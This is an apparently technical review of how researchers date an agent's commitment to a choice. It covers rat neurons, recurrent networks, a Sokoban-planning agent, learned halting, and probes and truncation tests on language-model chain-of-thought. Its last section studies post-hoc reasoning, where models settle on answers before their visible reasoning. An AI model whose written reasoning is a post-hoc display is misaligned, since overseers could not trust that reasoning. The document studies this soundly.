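In the model that Luo and colleagues fitted to their rats, reaching the bound can produce either a ramp or a step in a neuron's activity. A neuron with the same weight before and after the bound ramps up and levels off. A neuron with little weight before the bound shows a step, and one with little weight afterwards ramps up and then declines. In the sessions with the most reliable fits, 1,116 neurons were about equally involved in accumulation and commitment, 1,529 were more involved in accumulation and 414 were more involved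 in commitment. If the model is right, researchers could find ramps or steps depending on which neurons they recorded.

The two weights let the model fit all these shapes, so a good fit is only moderate evidence that one event causes them. A stricter test is to estimate the commitment time in the same trial from separate groups of neurons and check whether the estimates agree.

### Computing the split in an artificial network

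For an artificial agent, the researcher doesn't have to fit F because the update equation is known. With the hidden state h in place of z, the two parts are

internal part = f(W h(t) + b) − h(t)

input-driven part = f(W h(t) + U u(t) + b) − f(W h(t) + b)

Both are exact at every step of every trial. The researcher can also insert evidence during a silent wait and measure its effect.

The input usually contains more than evidence and may include the position of the agent's body or a go signal, so the researcher should set only the evidence to zero. The researcher should also split the change in the state instead of the state itself. In the coin-toss example, the last piece of evidence accounts for only a ninth of the variance in B's final total, but for all of the change at that step. If the researcher wants a two-dimensional picture, they should split the change before reducing it to two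 dimensions, because two hidden states that look the same in two dimensions can change in different ways.

Evidence may also keep moving parts of the network that have no effect on the choice. Suppose we give A an extra unit that simply copies the latest piece of evidence. The input-driven part would then never fall to zero, even though A had locked. The researcher therefore needs to know how evidence at step t affects the output at the later step T when the agent moves. For a very small change in the evidence, the chain rule gives

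effect on y(T) = V J(T−1) ... J(t+1) D(t) U

where D(t) is a grid with the slope of f for each unit at step t on its diagonal, and J(k) = D(k) W describes how a small change in the hidden state carries over from step k to the next. Standard training methods already compute products of this kind. If the agent moves during the trial, the calculation also has to include the effect of its movements on later inputs.

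For the self-exciting unit at rest, this product falls below 0.0001 after five steps, but a single input of −2 still reverses the unit. A tiny effect on the output shows that the choice is insensitive to weak evidence. The researcher has to run a switch test from the saved state to find out whether strong evidence could still reverse it.

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* applied a related analysis to artificial networks. It trained ordinary recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, along with three kinds of network without recurrence, to judge streams of clicks. All reached similar accuracy. The paper dated commitment to the first step at which the network's probability for one choice passed 0.9 and stayed above one half for the rest of the trial. It fitted the same kind of linear model it had used for the rats, instead of computing the split from the networks' own equations.

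When the task included a silent delay after the clicks, the largest eigenvalue rose after commitment in all three recurrent designs, by a median of 0.008 to 0.116. In the designs without recurrence, the change was between −0.017 and 0.003. When clicks continued until the end of the trial, the two groups were much less clearly separated, and only the LSTM exceeded the best design without recurrence. The criterion for commitment was a stable preference, which B can also have, so these results don't show that the networks had stopped using evidence.

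*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fits a similar linear model to recurrent networks in reinforcement-learning tasks to compare their dynamics.

Fitting a linear model to an artificial network gives up one of the main advantages of knowing its equations. A piece of evidence has the same effect in every state of a linear model, but in the self-exciting unit the effect of an input of −0.6 shrinks from −0.54 to −0.09 as the unit settles. This shrinking is the sign of commitment the researcher is looking for. A linear model can reveal it only if the researcher fits the model separately before and after a commitment time chosen by some other method. The exact equations show it step by step in a single trial.

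## Is an agent that delays still working out what to do?

Once agent A from the toy example locks its choice, it has nothing left to work out. It waits until step 12 only because the task doesn't let it move sooner. Another agent might wait just as long because it hasn't finished computing its answer. If a researcher makes both agents act early, the one that is only waiting should make the same choice, while the one that is still computing should tend to make a worse one.

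In most of the tasks described so far, evidence keeps arriving while the agent decides, so it is hard to separate computing from collecting evidence. A puzzle that is fully visible from the start avoids this difficulty.

### A puzzle with nothing hidden

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board at every step. It has no noise to average out and no earlier cue to remember, so if waiting helps it, the benefit must come from further computation.

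In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets. The agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 points per step, so training penalises every delay.

The agent's network has three recurrent layers. Each layer has 32 LSTM cells for every square of the board, and each cell receives input from its own square, the neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers in order three times, and each pass is called a "tick". The third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so nine layers of computation precede each move. The hidden state also carries over from one move to the next, so the network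 can continue a computation while the agent walks.

### Reading a plan square by square

Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at each square to find out what the agent planned to do. The box-direction probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, or that it never will. The agent-direction probe predicts which way the agent will next leave the square. The box-direction predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, trace routes from boxes to targets.

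Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here. No box ever leaves most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers used the F1 score instead, which combines two proportions:

precision = share of the predicted pushes that later happen

recall = share of the actual pushes that the probe predicted

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the agent will push boxes off 10 squares, and the probe marks 12 squares and gets 9 right. Its precision is 75 percent, its recall is 90 percent and its F1 score is 82 percent. The actual F1 scores were 86.4 percent for the box-direction probe and 72.3 percent for the agent-direction probe. The box-direction probe could predict more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead, but this figure excludes the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming.

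A probe might do well by solving part of the puzzle itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) checked this in a similar agent by training probes on the board alone. These did far worse than probes that read the hidden state, so the network does most of the route-finding.

### Changing the plan and watching the agent

The network could also compute a route and then make no use of it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the hidden state so that the probe would report a different move, and checked whether the agent's behaviour followed. Their edit was

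h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the activity at one square, p is the probe's weights for the new direction, and p·h is the score for that direction. The edit is the smallest change to h that raises the score to α. For example, if p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the score is 3. To raise it to 30, the edit adds 1.08 × (3, 4), so h becomes (4.24, 4.32). The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

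The average causal effect, the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended, was 49.3 percent for box directions but only 7.1 percent for agent directions. From the F1 scores alone, an observer would probably have concluded that the network relies on both. The researchers' explanation is that the agent plans mainly in terms of boxes, and that its own steps mostly follow from where the boxes have to go.

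About half of the box edits failed. Some called for a push that would have made the level unsolvable, and the agent seemed to resist these. The researchers therefore also reported a best-case score, which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any works without such a deadlock. This score was 82.5 percent for boxes and 20.7 percent for the agent. But three attempts succeed more often than one even if the agent resists nothing. If each attempt worked independently at the average rate, at least one would work in 87 percent of cases for boxes and 20 percent for the agent. The best-case scores are therefore weak evidence that the agent was rejecting bad pushes.

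Edits may also fail because they change the plan at only one square, while the rest of the hidden state still describes the old route. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually worked out a better one and followed it.

Bush and colleagues found that edits to the agent's own path worked better than edits to box routes, the opposite of the ranking above. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's "never" weights to the activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the required direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of levels, and edits to box routes in 56 to 81 percent. Random weights of similar size succeeded in roughly a third of levels or fewer, with very uneven results.

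With these edits, the researchers attempted an easier change than Taufeeque and colleagues, who tried to make an arbitrary change at one square of a difficult level. Both routes here solved the level, and the researchers changed several squares and kept the short route blocked throughout. How often behaviour follows an edited plan therefore depends on whether the new plan is consistent with what the rest of the network computes.

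The probe can also be at fault. In later work on the same agent, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, edited the network's own units directly. A channel is a set of units that compute the same thing at every square, and the researchers found channels that each stand for movement in one direction. Editing these raised the best-case score for agent movement from 20.7 to 53.2 percent:

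| | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the probe | 86.4% | 72.3% |
| Probe edits, average effect | 49.3% | 7.1% |
| Probe edits, best case | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Channel edits, best case | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The probes had given weight to channels that predicted the agent's movements without causing them, which partly explains the weak result for agent directions. The score for agent movement may still be too low, because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and the agent-movement channels matter only when it isn't.

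### How the network builds the plan

The path-channel study also describes how the network forms a plan. When a level begins, the network activates a few squares around each box and target. Its recurrent weights then extend these fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The weights extend fragments more strongly in straight lines than around turns. Walls produce negative activity. If a fragment runs into a wall, this activity spreads back along the fragment and erases it, so that another route can grow.

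Where two routes compete at the same square, the channels for different directions inhibit each other, and the stronger one suppresses the other. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at the start, but by the end of the second move only one was still active at the box's square. Removing the connections between the channels for the two directions left both routes active. In this example, the decision can be dated from the mechanism itself, without a probe or an accuracy threshold.

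What the network computes elsewhere can still change such a choice. In a larger level, the network extended a route backwards from a target, going straight on at a junction. Several squares later the route ran into a wall, and negative activity travelled back to the junction and let the other branch take over. The board had not changed, so new evidence did not cause the switch.

Some channels store moves that the agent will make much later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second box's move while a short-term channel represents the first box's. The long-term channels do not compete to determine the next move. After the first box has passed, the stored move transfers to a short-term channel. The agent can therefore have already chosen a move for one box while it is still choosing or carrying out moves for another.

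To test whether the network relies on a stored plan or rebuilds it before each move, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they did this to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3 percent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The network evidently keeps and uses much of its earlier work.

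### Extra time improves the plan

Researchers can also give an agent more time instead of forcing it to act early. In a thinking step, the network receives the same board again and the researchers don't carry out the move it selects. If the agent had finished planning when the level began, thinking steps should make no difference.

In the original study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 percent on levels of medium difficulty. More than 16 steps reduced it slightly. The plan that the probe decoded from the hidden state became longer and more accurate over the thinking steps. Bush and colleagues likewise found that their agent's plans improved over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks.

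"More accurate" here means closer to what the agent eventually did. A bad plan that the agent went on to follow would also score well, so a rising F1 score shows only that the agent is settling on a plan. The agent also solved more levels, which is the evidence that its plans got better.

The extra time seems to help by preventing hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without any, it put the first box on a target about four steps earlier when it had no thinking steps. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps began by moving the wrong box and then blocked another box's way to its target. With thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

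One control was a network without recurrence that had more than twice as many parameters as the recurrent agent. A probe read its plans with an F1 score of 84.5 percent, but the network computed each plan from scratch at every step, so spending more steps on the same board did not improve its plans. It solved 59 percent of medium levels, compared with 77 percent for the recurrent agent. An agent can therefore form a long-range plan without recurrence, but it needs recurrence to keep working on that plan from one move to the next.

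### Walking in circles

The trained agent sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle, leaving a square and returning to it without touching a box. It loses at least 0.2 points by doing this, and the board stays the same. The robots described earlier could store a choice in their position, but this agent can't do so by returning to where it started, so anything the circle accomplishes must happen in the hidden state.

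Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 circles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. If the agent circles because it needs time to plan, its plans should be poor when a circle begins and improve quickly during it. The researchers compared steps in circles with steps at the same point in other episodes, using the hard levels:

| | In circles | Outside circles |
|---|---|---|
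| F1 score at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Rise in F1 score per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Both predictions held. The faster improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a poor plan has more room to improve. The comparison matched steps by time but not by plan quality, so plans that start out equally poor might improve just as fast when the agent walks straight ahead.

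Interventions give stronger evidence. When the agent had six thinking steps before it could move, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. In another test, when the agent was about to start a circle, the researchers made it think for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution. In these levels, the circle seems to have mattered only because it gave the agent more time.

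The researchers also retrained the agent with an option to stand still, at a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The agent stood still more often when the penalty for doing so was lower. The total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed roughly constant, and the networks solved between 60 and 70 percent of levels. Agents that wandered by mistake would have had no reason to stand still instead. If the time had been useless, training should have removed it rather than shifting it to the option with the smaller penalty.

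### Circles without a purpose

Some circles appear to be accidental. About a quarter of the early ones remained after six thinking steps, although a few of those levels may have needed more time. The plan improved no faster during some circles than outside them. The agent also circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable, when there is nothing left to plan. A single circle is therefore poor evidence that the agent is still deciding.

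In a very simple level with two equally good paths, the agent walked three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. Its movements count as a circle, which could reflect planning time, a change of mind or a failure to hold on to the first choice. When the researchers edited the hidden state at the first step to favour one path, the agent kept to that path, which suggests that neither path was firmly favoured before the edit.

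Taufeeque and colleagues call most circles deliberate, but the network may not represent the fact that it is circling. A probe trained to detect circling reached an F1 score of only 31 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for always answering "yes". Training could have produced the circles without any internal signal for "not ready yet". For example, a weak or unfinished plan might not favour any push, so the agent would walk about until the plan favoured one strongly enough. The experiments show that the extra time is useful, but not what causes the network to take it.

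### Plans that change on the way

Besides standing still or circling, the agent can walk towards a box while it is still working out where to push it. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared Sokoban agents that ran through either two or four recurrent layers once per move. At first, probes found more complete plans in the four-layer agent. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. The two-layer agent, which did less computation per move, had apparently done some of its planning after it started moving.

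In Sokoban, the first step can come well before the decision. The first push is a better marker because the agent often can't undo it, but the agent may still not have chosen routes for the other boxes. In one of Taufeeque and colleagues' levels, the probe first showed the fourth box going down and then right, but the agent later revised the plan and pushed the box another way.

Bush and colleagues tried something close to a switch test by making walls appear or disappear after the level had started. In the examples they show, the agent abandoned a blocked route or adopted a better one that had just opened, so the plan can still change in response to new evidence after movement begins. To find a commitment time for each box, a researcher would have to repeat the change at every step.

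### Networks that learn when to stop

The Sokoban agent learned its own way to get more time to compute. Other networks have a separate mechanism that ends the computation, and the moment it does so looks like a natural date for the decision.

Grahek, Karkada Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement-Based Control of Information Processing in Recurrent Neural Networks*, connected a controller to a two-unit recurrent network that classified noisy evidence as left or right. At each step, the controller read the hidden state and chose whether to answer or take another step. Right answers earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 5 (the printed equation seems to have these reversed). When the penalty for each step was larger, the controller answered sooner and less accurately. The average number of steps was close to the number that would earn the most reward. However, each step brought new evidence,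 so this controller learned how long to keep collecting it.

In Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, the agent receives nothing new while it computes. Before each action, its network can refine its internal description of the current situation up to eight times. After step d it stops with probability s(d), so

P(stops after step d) = s(d) × (1 − s(1)) × ... × (1 − s(d−1))

If the network stops after the first step with probability 0.25 and after the second with probability 0.5, it takes exactly two steps in 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percent, of decisions. At the eighth step it has to act. Training rewards the choice of when to stop together with the action and charges for every step. (Two earlier methods, Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet, also train networks to choose their number of steps, but by how well they predict an answer.)

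Across twelve tasks, the trained agents took 3.3 steps on average. They earned more than the best agent with a fixed number of steps on seven tasks, less on four and the same on one. To test whether the longer computations were useful, Salla and Stepputtis made the agents act after a single step in the decisions where they would have taken the most steps. On the nine tasks where the method had beaten a fixed eight-step budget, this lowered the reward by 0.089 on average. Cutting short the same number of decisions at random lowered it by 0.043.

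Most of that gap arose because the targeted cuts removed more steps. When the researchers removed equal numbers of steps, the gap shrank from 0.046 to 0.012. The agents were therefore still working out what to do during their longer delays, but there is only modest evidence that they put the extra time where it helped most.

On one task, in which a robot had to deal with a rare misalignment while stacking cubes, cutting the longest computations to one step lowered the reward by only 0.003, from 0.592. The extra steps the network had chosen to take therefore added almost nothing to the reward. In a navigation task called FourRooms, cutting computation short lowered the reward considerably, but the agent still did worse than one with a fixed number of steps, and may often have stopped before it had found its best answer. A learned stopping point therefore shows when the network stops computing,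 which can be later or earlier than the point at which more time stops helping.

Forcing a network to answer early may not show whether it has decided. *FlexLoop* (2026) reports that networks trained to act after a fixed number of steps make much worse decisions when stopped sooner. The network may still be undecided at that point, or it may already have made a choice but hold it in a form that its readout never learned to use. Salla and Stepputtis reduced this problem by giving every step its own readout and training all of them. In other networks, a probe trained on the earlier steps could help show which explanation is correct.

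A network can also stop according to a fixed rule. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, applied the same block of layers repeatedly until the probabilities of the possible actions stopped changing. They measured the change between one loop and the next as

D = sum over actions of p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

and halted as soon as D fell below a threshold. If the probabilities of two actions go from 60 and 40 percent to 90 and 10, D is 0.31. If they then go to 91 and 9, D is about 0.0006. But D is also zero if they stay at 50 and 50, so an agent can halt without a preference. Probabilities may also hardly change for one loop and then shift later, as they might while a Sokoban plan is running towards a wall that the network hasn't yet taken into account.

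On Sokoban levels that it solved, this agent used more loops when more pushes remained, and a probe could predict its future pushes better after each loop. This agrees with the thinking-step experiments, in which levels that needed more thinking had longer solutions. Both agents seem to spend more time when there is more to plan.

None of this applies when the designer fixes the number of steps. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that always applied a recurrent block the same number of times before acting. More steps improved performance on most tasks, so the extra time was useful on average. But these agents took as long to make an easy decision as a hard one, so the length of the delay doesn't show when they settled on an action.

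### Whether training removes the delay

If thinking takes time and changes nothing outside the agent, an optimal agent would know what to do at once. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, prove this for a model in which an agent can either act or change an internal "thought state" at each step. If a reward loses 10 percent of its value with each step of delay, a one-step thought is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than 11 percent.

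In their example, an agent walks along a corridor to a goal. Initially, it walks the wrong way in one thought state and the right way in the other. After one round of learning, it changes its thought state first and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it does this only when far from the goal, and after ten it walks straight there from anywhere. The delay is useful early in training and disappears once the agent has learned to act well without it.

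The proof assumes that the agent can learn the best action for every situation, however much computation it takes to find that action. Real networks can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. Ghugare and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which an agent with too little computation per decision does arbitrarily worse than one with more. An agent that faces such a task may still need time to work out what to do, however long it trains.

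The Sokoban agent shows signs of both patterns. The benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training and grew slightly until about 200 million. It then slowly declined on medium levels, perhaps because the agent got better at judging when to take extra time on its own, but remained on hard levels until training ended at 2 billion steps.

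## When does a language model settle on an answer it has not yet written?

A language model also acts after a delay when it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning can run to thousands of words, and a researcher may be able to predict the answer from the model's internal activity before the model writes the first word.

Most language models are transformers, which have no hidden state of the kind described so far. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, where the newest token's activity draws on activity from all the earlier tokens. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer keeps what it computed for each earlier token, so any preference it forms while reading the question is still available a thousand tokens later, without an attractor to hold it.

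The text also serves as a memory, because the model reads back every token it writes, much as some of the agents described earlier read the traces they left in their surroundings. A computation that needs more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through this text.

As in Sokoban, the whole question is available from the start, so no outside evidence arrives during the reasoning. But each sentence can act as evidence for the next, and the model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so its reasoning can differ between runs on the same question. The commitment time is then the point after which no further reasoning would change the answer.

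Several studies from 2026 bear on this question, but they measure different things: whether an answer can be decoded before the reasoning starts, whether it stays the same when researchers cut the reasoning short and demand an answer, or whether it survives when they change the reasoning to support a different answer. An answer can pass the first two tests and fail the third, as agent B's choice would in the toy example.

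### Reading the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer in the models' activity at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe was the difference between the average activity before a final "yes" and that before a final "no". They scored it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

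The AUC was about 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether an action is socially acceptable. It was between 0.81 and 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, in which the model has to work out the order of several objects.

Logical deduction was also where reasoning tended to help most. Reasoning raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65 to 90 percent on that task, but only from 87 to 88 percent on anachronisms. If a model can answer a question without reasoning, it isn't surprising that a probe can read the answer before the reasoning starts. Such questions can make early decoding look more general than it is. Suppose a test has only yes-or-no questions, and 80 percent are easy ones for which the probe always reads the answer, while the rest are hard ones for which it guesses. The probe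 will be right 90 percent of the time, even though it can't read the answer to any question that needs reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different choice, whether to call an outside tool such as a weather service or to reply without one. They trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and tested the probes on two sets of prompts. Before the first token of reasoning, the AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and prompt set, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

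The prompts may explain part of this result, because some offer no tools and others offer only tools that don't fit the request. A probe that detected only whether a suitable tool was available would predict many of the decisions. The early predictions also agreed with those at the end of the reasoning in just over 80 percent of cases, so nearly a fifth of the choices may have changed during the reasoning.

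### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer at points throughout its reasoning. They studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The three methods were a probe that pools activity over all the tokens so far, an instruction to the model to answer immediately, and a second language model that read only the reasoning text so far and could reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer.

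On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the gap remained on the harder questions.

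Difficulty also depends on the model. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1, probes could predict the answer earliest for the largest model on MMLU-Redux, while the probe for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance accuracy.

Even a confident early reading could be wrong. One question asked for the output of a print command in Python 3. After DeepSeek-R1 had gone through each option, the probe gave 90 percent confidence to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model's text began to distinguish between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed too. Dating the decision to when the probe reached 90 percent would have given both the wrong time and the wrong answer.

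On other tasks, models show little sign of having an answer early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their solutions to 200 maths problems. Of the problems the models eventually got right, they had the right answer to fewer than 5 percent after the first step, and the share rose gradually after that.

### The word that comes next

A language model often mentions several candidate answers while reasoning. Just before it writes a candidate's name, its activity must contain the information needed to produce that name, whether or not that candidate is its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether this could make a probe's results misleading. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several symmetrical candidates and recorded its activity just before it first named a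 wrong one. They trained one probe to predict the next name and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

| Qwen3.5-4B, just before it names a wrong candidate | Accuracy | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the next name | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| Probe for the final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The model solved 98.7 percent of these puzzles, yet before the reasoning began, the probe for the final answer did no better than chance. Its accuracy was 18 percent at 16 tokens before the conclusion first stated the answer, 39 percent at four tokens and 86 percent at one token. A high reading this close to the answer mostly indicated that the model was about to write it.

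A swap test supported the same conclusion. Han and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer, just before a candidate's name, with activity from just before a different name in the same text. The model then wrote the other name in 70 percent of cases, and in 9 percent when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent with no replacement.

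Han and colleagues also found the opposite result in another experiment. They trained probes on Qwen3-8B as it reasoned about MMLU questions, using only positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. In one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its benchmark by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. The final-answer probe worked even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent, so it wasn't simply solving the question. It is unclear why the results differ from those of the puzzle experiment, since the model, task, positions and type of probe were all different. An attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

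A reading of a model's activity can also reflect the answer a question tends to elicit, whether or not the model goes on to give it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Applied just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking and in 5 of 6 that recommended driving. It gave that answer in only 4 of 23 cases with unrelated prompts. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. This is tentative with so few runs, but the oracle's answers clearly did not distinguish the two groups, so they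 can't show when the model made its choice in either.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A truncation test stops the reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then the opening of an answer for the model to complete. This gives a series of answers, from A₀ with no reasoning and A₁ after one sentence up to Aₙ. The last change of answer is the last point at which two neighbouring answers differ.

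For Qwen3-4B, the researchers report that the answer changed in only 32 percent of queries and that the model wrote 760 more tokens, on average, after the last change. Both figures combine very different tasks:

| Qwen3-4B | Answer never changes | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 856 |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
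| Numerical answers | 23.5% | 1,193 |

These figures ignore changes that lasted only a few sentences. The plain average of the last column is about 756, which appears to be the source of the 760. Counting brief late changes would lower that average to about 550. The token counts also seem to cover only queries in which the answer changed at least once. For tool choice, that is about 12 queries out of 1,000, yet they supply a quarter of the average.

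On harder tests the answers changed more often, but many still settled early. With smoothing, 33 to 67 percent of the reasoning came after the last change on AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answer never changed in 49 percent of queries, although only 5 percent of the final answers were correct. An answer may be stable just because the model guessed and its reasoning did not lead to a better answer.

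Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, removed many easy questions from the start. They kept only runs in which the model answered wrongly without reasoning and in which reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. They tested three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and again demanded an answer after every sentence. If pᵢ is the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise

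Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If the probability is 0.20 before the first sentence and 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.90 after sentences 1 to 4, the boundary is sentence 3, where the probability rises most. Every run has a largest rise, so this definition finds a boundary even when confidence grows evenly. But for one model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is good evidence of a sudden change.

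The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in many gemma-4-26B runs, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the type of model matters more than difficulty, but Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty. The filtering may explain part of this disagreement, because it removed the questions that needed no reasoning. Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later dropped it, so confidence alone did not identify the final choice.

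The researchers then trained probes to tell from the model's activity whether it had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. After training on one set of mathematics problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected the boundary at or shortly after the right sentence in 92 percent of runs and fired too early in 6 percent. Stopping the model at the first such signal kept 89 percent of its full accuracy and saved 39 percent of the tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98 percent of the accuracy and saved 26 percent of the tokens. The probes were trained on the results of the truncation test, so they share any bias in it.

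### When the demand creates the choice

A model that has to complete an answer can't reply that it is undecided. If it gives four options probabilities of 28, 24, 24 and 24 percent for 50 sentences, a researcher who records only the top option will record an early and perfectly stable decision. Scalena and colleagues partly avoid this by requiring a minimum confidence, but they acknowledge that the words they add push the model towards an answer when it might have gone on deliberating.

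The demand may also set off the computation that produces the answer. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 runs that had ended correctly, and separately replaced it with false reasoning that led to the opposite answer. These are the results for one of their models, Qwen 2.5 3B:

| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by false reasoning |
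|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 79%, 79% | 0.996 | 10% | 78% |
| Social acceptability | 88%, 87% | 0.998 | 0% | 38% |
| Sport | 70%, 81% | 0.903 | 16% | 38% |
| Logical deduction | 72%, 83% | 0.690 | 0% | 30% |

In logical deduction, removing the reasoning never changed the answer, although the probe could barely read that answer beforehand. The probe may have missed a choice that the model had stored in another form, or the model may have worked out the order of the objects only when it had to write the answer. The removal test shows that the model can answer without its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model had already chosen.

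Forcing a model to answer early can also lead to the opposite error, missing an answer that its activity already contains, as it could for networks that researchers stopped before their usual number of steps. In Boppana and colleagues' smaller models, the probe's accuracy rose during the reasoning while the accuracy of forced answers stayed about the same. The models' activity apparently contained an answer that they did not give when forced to respond.

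Cutting off the reasoning without asking for an answer can also make a wrong answer look less common than it is. Jo's first experiment stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,024 tokens, and reasoning seemed to reduce the share of runs that wrongly recommended walking to between 45 and 95 percent, depending on the prompt. Many of the other runs had run out of tokens before giving an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the range was 85 to 100 percent.

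### Changing the reasoning

False reasoning is the closest equivalent to a switch test, because it presents evidence against the original answer. In the table above, it changed 78 percent of the answers about anachronisms. These answers were among the easiest to read in advance and rarely depended on the reasoning. Across all five models, false reasoning changed between 52 and 78 percent of answers on that task. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed before the reasoning but open to being overridden. In the terms used here, the model had a preference but had not committed to it.

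The false reasoning did not state the answer it implied. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that a model given a finished solution tends to copy the answer stated there, so if the false reasoning had stated its answer, a change of answer would show only that the model can copy it. Even without a stated answer, the test depends on how persuasive the false reasoning is, just as a switch test depends on the strength of the contrary evidence.

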